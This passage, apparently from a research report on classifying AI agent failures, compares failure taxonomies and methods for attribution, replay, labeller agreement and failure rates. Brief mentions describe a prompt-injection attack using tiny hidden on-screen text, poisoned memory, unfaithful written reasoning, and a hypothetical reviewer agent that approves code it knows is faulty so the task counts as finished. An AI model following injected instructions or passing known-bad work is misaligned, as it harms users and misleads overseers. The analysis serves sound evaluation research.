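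Design faults form another large group. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category called "insufficient context" for cases where the model's input lacked essential information. If the surrounding software left that information out, the model could not have used it. MAST's specification group, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls system-design issues, includes both design faults and mistakes by agents.

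Microsoft's categories mostly describe attacks and harms. In one of the new ones, an attacker hides instructions on a screen in text too small for people to read, and the agent follows them. This is a failure of situation understanding rather than perception, even though the attack is visual, because the agent read the text correctly but treated a stranger's text as a legitimate instruction. The attack itself is a context factor.

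Taxonomies with similar headings can classify the same event differently. Suppose an agent leaves a bracket out of a tool call, so the software cannot run it. TRAIL classifies this as a formatting error, under reasoning. *UniACE* (2026), which applies six categories across several benchmarks, puts unparseable output under decisions. *Diagnosing with Insights* has a category for invocation problems under actions. Under the five functions, the missing bracket is normally an execution failure, because the agent had decided to make a valid call. Adding up the "reasoning" failures from several papers would therefore produce a meaningless total.

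### Mapping the categories onto the five functions

The table below matches a category to a cognitive function only if the category's definition identifies that function in nearly all cases. The last three rows list the remaining categories: those that could belong to several functions, those that may not involve any function, and those that never involve one.

| Function | MAST | TRAIL | AgentRx | AgentDebug |
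|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | – | – | – | – |
| Situation understanding | – | Language-only hallucination; incorrect problem identification | – | – |
| Planning | Task derailment | Goal deviation | – | Planning |
| Execution | Reasoning-action mismatch | Formatting errors | – | Action |
| Coordination | Information withholding | – | – | – |
| **Several functions** | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; step repetition; unawareness of when to stop; failure to ask for clarification; ignoring another agent's input; premature termination; incorrect verification | Tool-related hallucination; poor information retrieval; misinterpretation of tool output; tool selection error; instruction non-compliance; resource abuse (repeated tool calls); task orchestration error | Failure to follow instructions or the plan; invention of information; invalid invocation; misinterpretation of tool output;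 intent–plan misalignment | Reflection |
| **One or more functions, or none** | Loss of conversation history; conversation reset; no or incomplete verification | Context handling failure; resource not found; resource exhaustion; timeout | Under-specified user intent | Memory |
| **No function** | – | Incorrect tool definition; environment setup error; rate limiting; authentication error; service error | Intent not supported; guardrails triggered; system failure | System-level operations |

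Some of these placements are debatable. For example, "information withholding" is a coordination failure if nobody had made the agent responsible for passing the information on, but an execution failure if the agent had planned to send it and forgot. Even so, only three of MAST's 14 modes, four of TRAIL's 20 and none of AgentRx's nine fit a single function reasonably well.

The perception row is empty in all four columns because the taxonomies group misreadings with mistakes of interpretation. *Error taxonomy*, from Patronus AI, the company behind TRAIL, defines misinterpretation of tool output as misreading or misapplying a tool's result. In one of AgentRx's retail runs, an agent looked up a T-shirt and reported that 11 options were available, which contradicted the shop's reply. The agent may have overlooked an entry marked as unavailable, which would be a failure of perception, or read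 every entry correctly and then miscounted, which would be a failure of understanding. The 52 AgentRx runs labeled as misinterpretation of tool output could be any mix of the two.

AgentRx describes "intent–plan misalignment" in two conflicting ways. Its definition describes an agent that misinterprets the user's goal, which is a failure of understanding. Elsewhere, Barke and colleagues describe it as forming the wrong plan from the correct intent, which is a failure of planning. An evaluator who doesn't know which description the annotators followed would need to re-examine the 13 runs in this category.

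Of the 169 AgentRx runs, 124 have labels that could refer to more than one function. The other 45, about a quarter, have labels that often or always point to the request or the surroundings. For example, an under-specified request is a context factor if the agent had no way to get the missing details. If the agent could have asked the user but carried on without asking, planning may have failed.

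Group names can also mislead. MAST's group for misalignment between agents seems to cover only coordination failures, but it includes reasoning-action mismatch, which a single agent can produce. The group's 36.9% share is therefore not an estimate of coordination failures.

Labels can also change meaning as researchers reuse them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* matches one of its cases to MAST's mode 2.4, which it describes as agents converging on different interpretations of the same target, but in MAST that mode is information withholding. The paper adds that the case does not fit any single mode cleanly, but an evaluator who had only the code 2.4 would have recorded the wrong problem.

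Some MAST modes may not apply when agents cannot see each other's work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies such agents, each with its own context. Its taxonomy has no counterpart for conversation reset, step repetition or loss of conversation history, because in MAST these failures require a process that the agents share. It also adds failures with no MAST equivalent, such as one agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs. Since separate context windows define a team here, these additions are closer to coordination failures than much of MAST's misalignment group is.

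### One label, seven possible causes

In one of Cemri and Pan's examples, a team of agents writes a chess program. The program passes superficial checks, such as whether the code compiles, but is never tested against the rules of chess, and it turns out to be faulty. This is a verification failure, and an engineer can act on that description immediately by adding a better test, but an analyst who wants to know which cognitive function failed has to read beyond it.

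Suppose one agent wrote the program and another had the job of reviewing it. The same label could then cover any of these cases:

| What the analyst finds in the trace | Classification |
|---|---|
| The developer told the reviewer only to check that the code compiles | No failure by the reviewer; the narrow instruction is a context factor |
| The reviewer had to confirm that the game works, but planned nothing beyond compiling it | Planning |
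| The reviewer decided to play a test game and then skipped it | Execution |
| The test game ended with an error message, which the reviewer recorded as a pass | Perception |
| The reviewer saw a king move into check and did not realize that this is illegal | Situation understanding |
| Each agent did its assigned work, and each left the test game to the other | Coordination |
| The reviewer recognized the fault and approved the program anyway so that the task would count as finished | Possibly motive |

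To choose between these rows, the analyst needs the reviewer's instructions, its stated plan, the commands it ran and the replies it received, none of which are in the label. The analyst also needs the messages between the two agents, because without them a coordination failure looks just like a planning failure by the reviewer.

The original bug needs its own label. If the programming agent misunderstood a rule of chess when it wrote the code, the bug came from a failure of understanding, whatever the reviewer did later.

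The alternatives have different implications for a new task. A reviewer that misreads error messages will probably also misread them when it reviews a payroll program, but one that does not know the rules of chess may review that program well. If the developer's instruction was too narrow, the case is not evidence against the reviewer. Pooling all seven under "verification" would hide these differences, just as a single misreading rate for tables and charts does.

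A real case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* is similarly hard to classify. A chain of agents estimated the probability of an event, and the later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied substantial evidence. This was a failure of perception if an earlier agent had plainly written that it found nothing and a later one recorded this as support. It was a failure of understanding if the earlier agent's notes were vague and the later one took them for strong evidence.

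Even a narrow label can lead to the wrong cognitive function. In one TRAIL trace, an agent wrote that it would call its search agent, but its code only printed the request. The annotators labelled this a tool selection error, which TRAIL lists under decision making, so someone translating the label alone would classify it as a planning failure. But the agent chose the right tool and then failed to call it, which makes this an execution failure. The annotators' short description is enough to show this, so such descriptions are worth keeping.

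### Which data an evaluator could reuse

Very few labels can be used directly to count failures by cognitive function. MAST's reasoning-action mismatch is the best candidate because it means almost the same thing as an execution failure. TRAIL's labels for language-only hallucination and incorrect problem identification should mostly mark failures of understanding, though a spot check would be wise.

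Evaluators can also use labels for service outages and rate limits as they stand, to set aside failures that were not the agent's fault. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) separates these failures explicitly, using fixed rules to identify infrastructure faults in the logs and a language model with human guidance to judge the remaining errors. Some error codes still need care, because a "resource not found" error, for example, could mean that a website had removed a page or that the agent had invented the address.

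Most of the rest needs relabelling, and AgentRx is probably the best place to start. Besides the main label, each record lists the run's failures in order, with the step, a description and the annotator's reason. The lists for the 44 Magentic-One runs contain 295 failures. The annotators also marked failures from which the agent later recovered, so an evaluator can count recoveries too. Annotating all 170 runs took 62.5 hours, and relabelling should go faster because the annotators have already located the failures.

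TRAIL is nearly as convenient because it records the location, evidence and description of every error. Its traces contain only text, so they can't show how well agents read charts or screenshots. MAST has far more runs, but it labels each run as a whole. At AgentRx's pace of roughly 22 minutes per run, relabelling all 1,642 would take about 600 hours, so relabelling a sample would be more practical.

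An important advantage of MAST is that Cemri and Pan report how often each failure mode occurs in successful runs as well as failed ones. AgentRx includes only failed runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites research on coding agents in which many passing runs relied on brittle trial and error. Data sets that leave out successful runs miss the mistakes in those runs and many of the opportunities to make mistakes.

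Evaluators who combine these collections have to check for duplicates. AgentRx includes 35 runs from MAST and 54 from Who&When, so the same failure could enter a pooled data set twice under different labels. TRAIL and AgentDebug both use GAIA questions, so they are not fully independent.

The published totals are not comparable either, because the researchers counted different things. TRAIL's annotators recorded every error they found, an average of nearly six per trace. AgentRx's main label covers one failure per run. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, counts the first subtask that went wrong and ignores corrected errors that did not affect the outcome. A run in which an agent misreads five figures and corrects four could therefore count as five failures in TRAIL and one in *Aegis*.

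Some published results are no use for estimating failure rates. Microsoft's taxonomy has no traces or counts, though it is a good source of conditions to test, such as hidden text or a poisoned memory. *UniACE* reports each category as a share of a model's failure labels, so two models that fail in the same proportions have identical distributions even if one fails half as often. Readers can't recover the failure rates from these shares without the underlying runs.

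The traces also come from older models. AgentRx's τ-bench runs used GPT-4o, and TRAIL's traces came from o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may fail far less often and in different proportions. The old traces are therefore better suited to testing whether analysts agree on the five functions than to estimating current failure rates, because labelling a misread figure is much the same problem whichever model misread it.

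## Assigning a failure to a function

Relabelling a trace by function depends on finding the error that mattered. Researchers call this work failure attribution, which means deciding which step, agent or function caused a run to fail. An analyst can proceed in this order:

1. Rule out faults in the benchmark and in its grader, the program that decides whether a run succeeded.
2. Find the first error from which the agent did not recover.
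3. Name the function that failed at that step, or write "undetermined" if the trace leaves it open.
4. Record the context factors, such as the length of the documents, the clarity of the instructions and the version of the model.
5. Give a sample of the traces to a second person, who labels them without seeing the first set of labels.

### Checking the test and recording the context

A benchmark can mark a run as failed even though the agent did nothing wrong, because the answer key is mistaken or the task is impossible. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) traced failed runs to their causes in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, their annotators checked, for example, whether a website lacked the information an agent was looking for.

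In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested their grader before they tested any agents. Their benchmark consists of back-office tasks for an online retailer, such as refunding late deliveries and handling product recalls. On each of 720 tasks, the grader passed a dummy agent that produced the expected result and failed one that did nothing. But this check can't reveal a wrong answer key, because the first dummy worked from the same key. An analyst still has to compare the key with the task, at least for a sample of the failed runs.

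Step limits can mislead too. In 31 of Canale and Soulis's runs the agent reached its step limit, but in 26 of those it had already completed the task. An analyst looking for the fatal error in those 26 runs might well have blamed a harmless slip.

Context factors are easy to record in this benchmark because a program builds the tasks and adds difficulties such as an outdated policy document or two customers with the same name. For other traces, the analyst should note the context before choosing the function. Otherwise, the analyst may be tempted to record only the conditions that fit the label.

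### Three rules for choosing the cause

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's March invoice, and the trace contains these steps:

| Step | What the agent does | Function that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Decides to open the March invoice, opens February's, notices and opens the right one | Execution, with recovery |
| 5 | Reads the total of €8,410 as €8,140 | Perception |
| 9 | Reads €8,410 correctly on the supplier's statement, but takes the difference for a discount | Situation understanding |
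| 12 | Pays €8,140, as it had decided | None |

An analyst who blames the first error would choose step 2 and record an execution failure, even though the agent corrected that error at once. *Diagnosing with Insights* criticizes Who&When, the data set that Zhang and colleagues built, on these grounds, because its label typically marks the first potential mistake. Capable agents often repair early mistakes, so blaming the first error becomes less accurate as agents improve. An analyst who ignores errors from which the agent recovered would choose step 5 instead.

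Another rule is to blame the last error that the agent could still have corrected. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes finding the point where failure became inevitable as part of failure diagnosis. In the invoice run, the last error before the payment went out was the false discount at step 9. This rule helps an engineer decide where to put a safeguard. But it shifts blame from the function that introduced an error to the last function that could have caught it, so an evaluator using it would undercount misreadings.

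The remaining rule is to blame the step whose correction makes the run succeed. Correcting step 5 or step 9 would do that. So would replacing the payment at step 12, even though no function failed there. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the responsible step is often not unique, and that analysts can reasonably name different ones. Zhang and colleagues choose a single step by defining the "decisive error" as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would turn failure into success, which again is step 5.

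The decisive error and the first unrecovered error will usually be the same step, but not when a run contains two independent fatal mistakes. If the agent misreads the total and also forgets to send the supplier a required confirmation, correcting only one of these mistakes doesn't prevent the run from failing. No single step is then decisive, although two functions have failed. This is a good reason to start from the first unrecovered error and use the effect of a correction as a test. The analyst should also record every other error, because the main label covers only one.

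### Replaying a run with one step corrected

To test a label, an analyst can restore the run to the moment before the suspected step, correct that step and let the same agent continue. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that claims about causes need this kind of evidence. Someone who only reads a finished trace can't tell a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it.

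Testing a function label requires a narrow correction. In the invoice run, the analyst would change only the misread total in the agent's notes. If the agent then pays the right amount, that supports the perception label. Handing the agent the correct payment command at step 12 would also rescue the run, but it would not show what went wrong. The correction also has to come before the error changes the outside world. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that after such a change, a corrected history no longer matches the world. If the wrong payment has already gone out, correcting the notes would leave the agent with a record that contradicts the bank account.

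Canale and Soulis used replay to score how well AI models diagnose failures. They collected 62 failures that recurred when agents tried the task again, showed each failed run to 13 models, and asked each model to pick one step and propose a replacement action. The original agent then continued from the replacement action five times. As a control, they also replayed the agent's own action at the same step five times, and they subtracted the control's success rate from the success rate after the correction. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. After its corrections, the agents succeeded in 55.8% of continuations, 51.3 percentage points more than in the control.

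In one of these runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the grader found the final email missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once in the control. Three models instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded between one and three times out of five, compared with none in the control. The first repair suggests that the email was badly written, and the second suggests that the agent lacked information. Replay therefore shows where a change could have made a run succeed, but the analyst still has to work out which function failed.

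Some of the benchmark's tasks put essential information in images, such as a handwritten delivery date. In 17 of the 33 failures on these tasks, the agent never opened an image. These 17 were more likely planning failures, since the agent had no image to misread, but a data set organized by task would probably file them under visual perception. Two of the diagnosing models couldn't process images but still did well on these tasks, because telling the agent to look at the images was often a good correction.

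### Why one replay is not enough

Agents often succeed on a second attempt without any help. In *MASIF* (2026), 42.1% of one mathematics system's failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, and correcting the suspected error brought no clear further benefit. In four of the seven set-ups tested, however, substantially more runs succeeded with corrections than with unchanged replays.

If an agent succeeds after 40% of unchanged restarts, a single success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped. Five successes out of five are stronger evidence, because they would happen only about 1% of the time if the correction had no effect. Requiring all five to succeed can still miss a useful correction, since one that doubles the success rate to 80% will produce five successes only about a third of the time.

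Repeats make an analyst more likely to blame a harmless step if only the best result counts. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if at least one replacement turns failure into success. If each of five replacements has a 40% chance of succeeding by luck, an analyst using this rule would blame a harmless step 92% of the time, so the unchanged control matters as much as the number of repeats.

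Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely next word, doesn't remove the variation between runs. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed runs at temperature zero and reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time. When they replayed the recorded model and tool replies up to a chosen point, the figure rose to 81%.

The restored state also has to match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random 20% of the time, then restored each state repeatedly. The copies matched one another in all 24 cases but differed from the original run in 20. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference. The final grades matched in every case, so comparing grades alone would not have revealed the problem.

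Canale and Soulis avoided much of this noise by discarding any failure that disappeared in more than one of five unchanged replays, which makes for a clean test of diagnosis. An evaluator measuring failure rates can't do the same, because occasional errors are part of the rate. Testing the labels of those errors will take more repeats.

### How well models find the failing step

Like replay, reading traces takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues gathered 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems for Who&When. Three annotators spent many hours naming the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then had language models do the same task by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for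 the step.

Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step, because a system may have only a few agents. In one test in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a model identified the right agent in 59.8% of runs and the right step in 6.9%. Assigning a failure to a function depends on finding the step, since one agent may use every function.

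By October 2026, the best step accuracy on Who&When was about 50%. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a language model map which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then follow those links in both directions from suspicious steps. The method found the exact step in 52.7% of runs and came within three steps in 71.7%. In the longest runs, with 33 to 130 steps, it found the exact step in only 17.2%.

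Strong models do nearly as well with plain prompting. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52% on short logs for GPT-5.6 Terra and 39% on long ones for Opus 4.8. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so a difference of a few points between models means little. Newer models, such as the GPT-6 Astra that Canale and Soulis tested, may do better.

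Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. *Who&When Pro* replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, injected one error and let the run continue, so no annotators were needed to identify the failing step. Deng and colleagues' method found that step in 80.3% of 300 sampled text runs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 91% with a classifier that uses a language model's internal activations and was trained on other runs from the same collection. When trained on different data, the classifier found the step in only 45% and 33% of runs in the two parts of Who&When.

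Injected errors may be easier to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined two agent systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. A simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the errors, even though it looked at one step at a time and couldn't check a step against the rest of the run. In one of the systems, the written reasoning stopped right after the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but they lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, while untrained models lost at most nine.

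Xu and Gao also tested models on 55 failures that arose naturally in another data set. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found 54.5% of them, close to the best results on Who&When. This rate seems a more realistic estimate for real traces than 80% or 91%.

Scores also depend on the rule annotators used to choose the cause. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) covers customer-service runs in which agents often failed by leaving something out. On one set, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse because it tended to name an early root cause, while the labels marked the late point where the agent gave up. An evaluator looking for the first unrecovered error might well prefer GPT-4o's answers.

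Correctly identifying the step where a run failed doesn't establish which function failed. On the Who&When Pro sample, the method of Deng and colleagues picked the right kind of error from a list of 18 in at most 41% of runs. Several kinds may belong to one function, so accuracy by function could be higher. Still, models currently seem better suited to narrowing where a person should look than to assigning the function.

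### Agreement between labellers

The procedure ends with a second labeller because people also disagree about labels. Raw agreement between labellers overstates reliability because some matches happen by chance. Two analysts who each labelled failures at random, assigning 35% to planning, 25% to perception, 20% to situation understanding, 15% to execution and 5% to coordination, would still agree on 25% of failures, the sum of the squared shares.

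Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two analysts agree on 70% of failures, kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and 0.80 as the minimum in many texts.

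Kappa can be very low when almost every item gets the same label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but kappa was 0.067. They had marked nearly everything as correct, so chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. A data set in which planning accounts for nearly all failures would have the same problem, so evaluators should publish both percent agreement and kappa.

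*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) comes closest to labelling by function, because its annotators had to name the stage and the capability that failed. Initial agreement was poor, with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries were unclear. The later figures of 0.72 and 0.81 are higher, but they measure agreement between a person and a language model, and only on the name of the failure.

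Luan and colleagues used four categories derived from MAST. Three annotators reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.62 on the main category, and all three chose the same step in 74% of runs. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* reports human agreement rates of about 0.70 and 0.67 on TRAIL's web-research traces, but those people were grading six qualities defined in that paper, not applying TRAIL's error types.

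Language models vary just as much when they do the labelling. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models named failure modes on six tasks, and the kappa between them ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, with low values on the tasks with the more complex lists of modes. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% agreement between two models and a kappa of 0.82. These figures imply that the models would agree about 50% of the time by chance, as with two equally common labels, so the choice was probably simpler than one between five functions.

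Discussing the definitions helps annotators agree. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators agreed on 71.4% of the cases in one data set before such a discussion, and their agreement on the same kind of label was 88.2% afterwards. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* also changes the categories, merging or relabelling them over up to five rounds until the average kappa between four language models reaches 0.75. If analysts couldn't tell perception from situation understanding, it would be honest to merge the two, although a rate for the merged category would predict less.

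Two analysts can agree often and still mislabel failures if they share a misconception. In 113 of Luan and colleagues' 536 runs, a fourth annotator who reviewed all the evidence chose a different set of categories from the combined set the first three had proposed. The second labeller's sample should also include some steps without errors, as it did in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, to show whether analysts find failures where there are none.

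### What mislabelling does to the counts

Zhang and colleagues found that totals over many runs were more reliable than the labels of single runs, which is expected if individual labeling mistakes partly cancel. These mistakes cancel poorly when one category is much larger than another.

Suppose a set of traces contains 50 planning failures and 10 execution failures, and the analysts label a fifth of the planning failures as execution. The planning count falls by a fifth, from 50 to 40, but the execution count doubles, from 10 to 20. Although the analysts have labelled 50 of the 60 failures (83%) correctly, an execution failure rate based on their labels would be twice the true rate. If they also label a fifth of the execution failures as planning, the execution count only drops to 18.

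This mistake is easy to make when the trace doesn't record what the agent decided. Evaluators can't detect it from an overall kappa. They need a table that cross-tabulates the first analyst's labels with the functions assigned in a more careful review.

Analysts can correct the totals using a table that compares the original labels with those from a review. If 40 failures are labeled planning and 20 execution, and the review shows that a fifth of planning failures are mislabeled as execution, with no errors in the other direction, then the 40 planning labels represent 40 / 0.8 = 50 failures. That leaves 10 for execution. The precision of this correction depends on the size of the review. With only 25 planning failures in the review, the estimate of one fifth has a standard error of eight percentage points, and changing it by that much in either direction puts the corrected execution count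 anywhere from about 4 to 15. A small review can therefore show that the boundary between planning and execution is unreliable, yet have too few cases to correct the counts accurately.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often contains what a labeller needs, such as how the agent read a figure or what it decided. Models that diagnose failures rely heavily on it. Xu and Gao tested three models that had found the error in 56% to 59% of runs by a text-game agent. When they removed the written reasoning from the 311 traces, those rates fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. The errors were injected, however, and may have been plainer in the written reasoning than natural mistakes would be.

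The result shows that written reasoning helps locate an error, but not that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the agent to act. Mythos 5 gave one-sided arguments that its target was simulated, which is one reason to doubt that such reasoning is faithful.

A model may also register something without writing it down. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models as they read failed runs. For one of them, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the failing step in 48% of short logs, while the model's own written answers identified it in at most 14%. Training on labelled logs gave the classifiers an advantage, so the gap may overstate what the models could have reported. Even so, an agent that never mentions a figure may still have read it, so its silence is weak evidence of a perception failure.

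Models are also less likely to correct false claims in their own text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models saw identical false claims either as their own thoughts or as messages from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims appeared to come from elsewhere. An agent that carries a mistake through its reasoning may therefore know enough to recognize it, so a labeller can't infer from the mistake alone that the agent's background knowledge is false.

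The faithfulness of an agent's written reasoning matters most when deciding whether a failure belongs to planning or execution. If the web agent writes that it will take one train but clicks another, it may have made an execution error. But the written reasoning may also have had little influence on the choice, in which case "execution" is the wrong label.

An analyst can test this by editing the reasoning and replaying the run. In the invoice example, they would change the agent's note from €8,140 to €8,410 and continue the run from there several times, alongside an unedited control. If the payment changes with the note, the agent was using the note. If the agent keeps paying €8,140, the figure must have reached the payment by another route, perhaps through a second misreading of the invoice. If the analyst can't run this test, they should give more weight to what the agent received and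 did than to its explanation.

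## Turning labelled failures into rates

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on 200 tasks, each needing one plan and ten tool calls, and finds that 15 runs failed because of planning and 15 because of execution. The agent had 200 chances to plan badly and 2,000 chances to make a bad call, so its failure rates are 7.5% per plan and 0.75% per call. The rate for planning is ten times higher, even though each function accounts for half of the failures.

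These rates lead to very different forecasts for longer work. On a job with one plan and 100 calls, the agent would still fail through planning 7.5% of the time, but it would fail through execution about 53% of the time if calls fail independently. A function's share of failures can also change because another function improved. If a new version cuts planning failures from 15 to 5, execution's share rises from 50% to 75%, although the agent executes no worse than before.

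The random error in a failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures, so a large denominator does not by itself make the rate precise. With 15 failures, the standard error is about a quarter of the rate, whether the denominator counts plans or calls. When no failures are observed, the number of opportunities limits how high the true rate could plausibly be. An agent with a true coordination failure rate of 7% would get through 40 handovers without a failure about 5% of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of reliability.

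### What counts as an opportunity

| Function | One opportunity | Example from an invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A fact in a source that the task requires the agent to read | The total on an invoice |
| Situation understanding | A conclusion the agent has to draw from several facts | Whether two invoices are for the same delivery |
| Planning | A plan or decision, including any revision that new information calls for | Which invoices to pay today |
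| Execution | An action the agent has decided on | A payment command |
| Coordination | A point where the work of separate agents or people has to fit together | Passing an approved invoice to a payment agent |

Evaluators have some choice in the size of the unit. They could count documents instead of facts, as long as the forecast for the new task uses the same unit and its documents are about as dense.

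The length of the log can overstate the number of opportunities because it includes retries. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If the agent never gets two of the twenty right, its failure rate is 10%. Dividing by all eighty calls gives 2.5%, which makes the agent look more reliable because it retried more. It is better to count repeated attempts at the same action as one opportunity, so the ten calls per task in the first example exclude retries.

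The agent also has to reach an opportunity before it can fail there. For example, the runs in Canale and Soulis's benchmark in which the agent never opened an image add nothing to the denominator for perception.

Software can do some of the counting. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, divides the number of tool replies containing an error keyword by the number of calls. This gives a lower bound, because a call that opens the wrong file may return no error message. The benchmark also divides edits to files the agent had not read by all edits. Edits are a suitable denominator because an agent cannot make this mistake while searching or sending a message.

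Decisions are harder to count because logs often don't record them. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) finds them by comparing several attempts at one task. Where two attempts reach an equivalent point and then diverge, a model has to pick the better branch, and its choice is checked against the later results. The score is the fraction of these pairs of branches for which the model picks correctly. This method misses decisions on which every attempt agreed, including those that every attempt got wrong, and it tests whether a model can choose a good plan rather than come up with one.

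### Errors the agent corrected

Suppose the 200 traces also contain 45 execution errors that the agent corrected. In total, the agent made 60 errors in 2,000 calls, or 3% per call, and recovered from 75% of them. The rate of unrecovered errors is still 0.75%.

An evaluator needs both the error rate and the recovery rate because some tasks give an agent fewer chances to correct its errors. On a job with ten independent calls, the agent would fail because of execution errors about 7% of the time if it corrected itself as often as before. It would fail 26% of the time if every error were final, as might be the case when each call sends a payment.

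In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recovered from their errors in 1,259 traces of website and desktop application use. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked them. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%, typically within two or three steps. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the recovery rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so recovery rates, like error rates, may not carry over to a new model. On a separate set of web tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors, but those traces had no screenshots, so some recoveries may have been impossible to confirm.

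Error recovery does not fully determine whether an agent completes a task. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they recovered from every labelled error and 20.6% of those on which they recovered from none. Every unrecovered error in the invented example caused the task to fail, but for real agents an evaluator also has to estimate how often an unrecovered error does so.

Data sets that contain only failed runs can't be used to estimate recovery rates. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, and no response removed the main error in any of them. This is almost true by definition, because the main error recorded for each run was the earliest one whose effects reached the final failure.

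IDHEAS accounts for recovery by dividing the probability of a failure mode by a recovery factor. A factor of 4 would match the 75% in the example. The default is 1, which means no recovery, and NRC guidance allows a higher value only under four conditions:

- People can go back and redo the failed step.
- A cue reveals the error.
- Somebody is responsible for noticing the cue.
- Enough time remains to put the error right.

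These conditions are easy to apply to AI agents. An agent that types a wrong figure into a spreadsheet may meet the first and last conditions but not the second, if nothing on the screen looks wrong.

The guidance also warns analysts not to count recovery twice, because the NRC's base probabilities come from people who were already checking their own or each other's work. An evaluator who divided the 0.75% rate by 4 would make this mistake.

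### Runs that end early

When a run stops at its first serious failure, the evaluator can't see any failures that would have come later. Suppose 40 of 100 runs end because of a bad plan before execution starts, and 12 of the other 60 end because of an execution failure. Execution failed in 12% of all runs but in 20% of the runs that reached it. If a new model planned perfectly and still failed at execution 20% of the time, the evaluator should expect 20 execution failures in 100 runs instead of 12, which could easily look like a decline in execution.

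Runs can also stop for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues searched the text of the 58 hand-built runs in Who&When and found that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the controlling agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients leave a trial before it ends. Their standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which, applied to runs, divides the failures at each step by the number of runs still going. Suppose 100 runs start and 10 fail at the first call. A service outage then stops another 30, and 6 of the remaining 60 fail at the second call. The failure rate is 10% at each call, so the chance of getting through both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of failing is 19%. Dividing all 16 failures by 100 runs would give 16%.

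*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied this method to 84,540 runs of a game modelled on the marshmallow test for children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the game or keep waiting for a larger one. About 6.2% of agents took the small reward at the first step and 17.6% took it at some point, so the rate after the first step was roughly 0.7% per step. An average over all 20 steps would therefore badly underestimate the risk in a short game. An evaluator can calculate the failure rate at each tool call in the same way, although giving in to temptation is not one of the five functions.

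The correction assumes that the stopped runs would have failed as often as the others. This is plausible for a random outage but not for a step limit, because an agent that reaches the limit is often already struggling with the task. Without this assumption, the data only give bounds on the failure probability. In the outage example, it could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 30 stopped runs would have failed, to 46%, if all of them would have.

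### Tests that isolate one function

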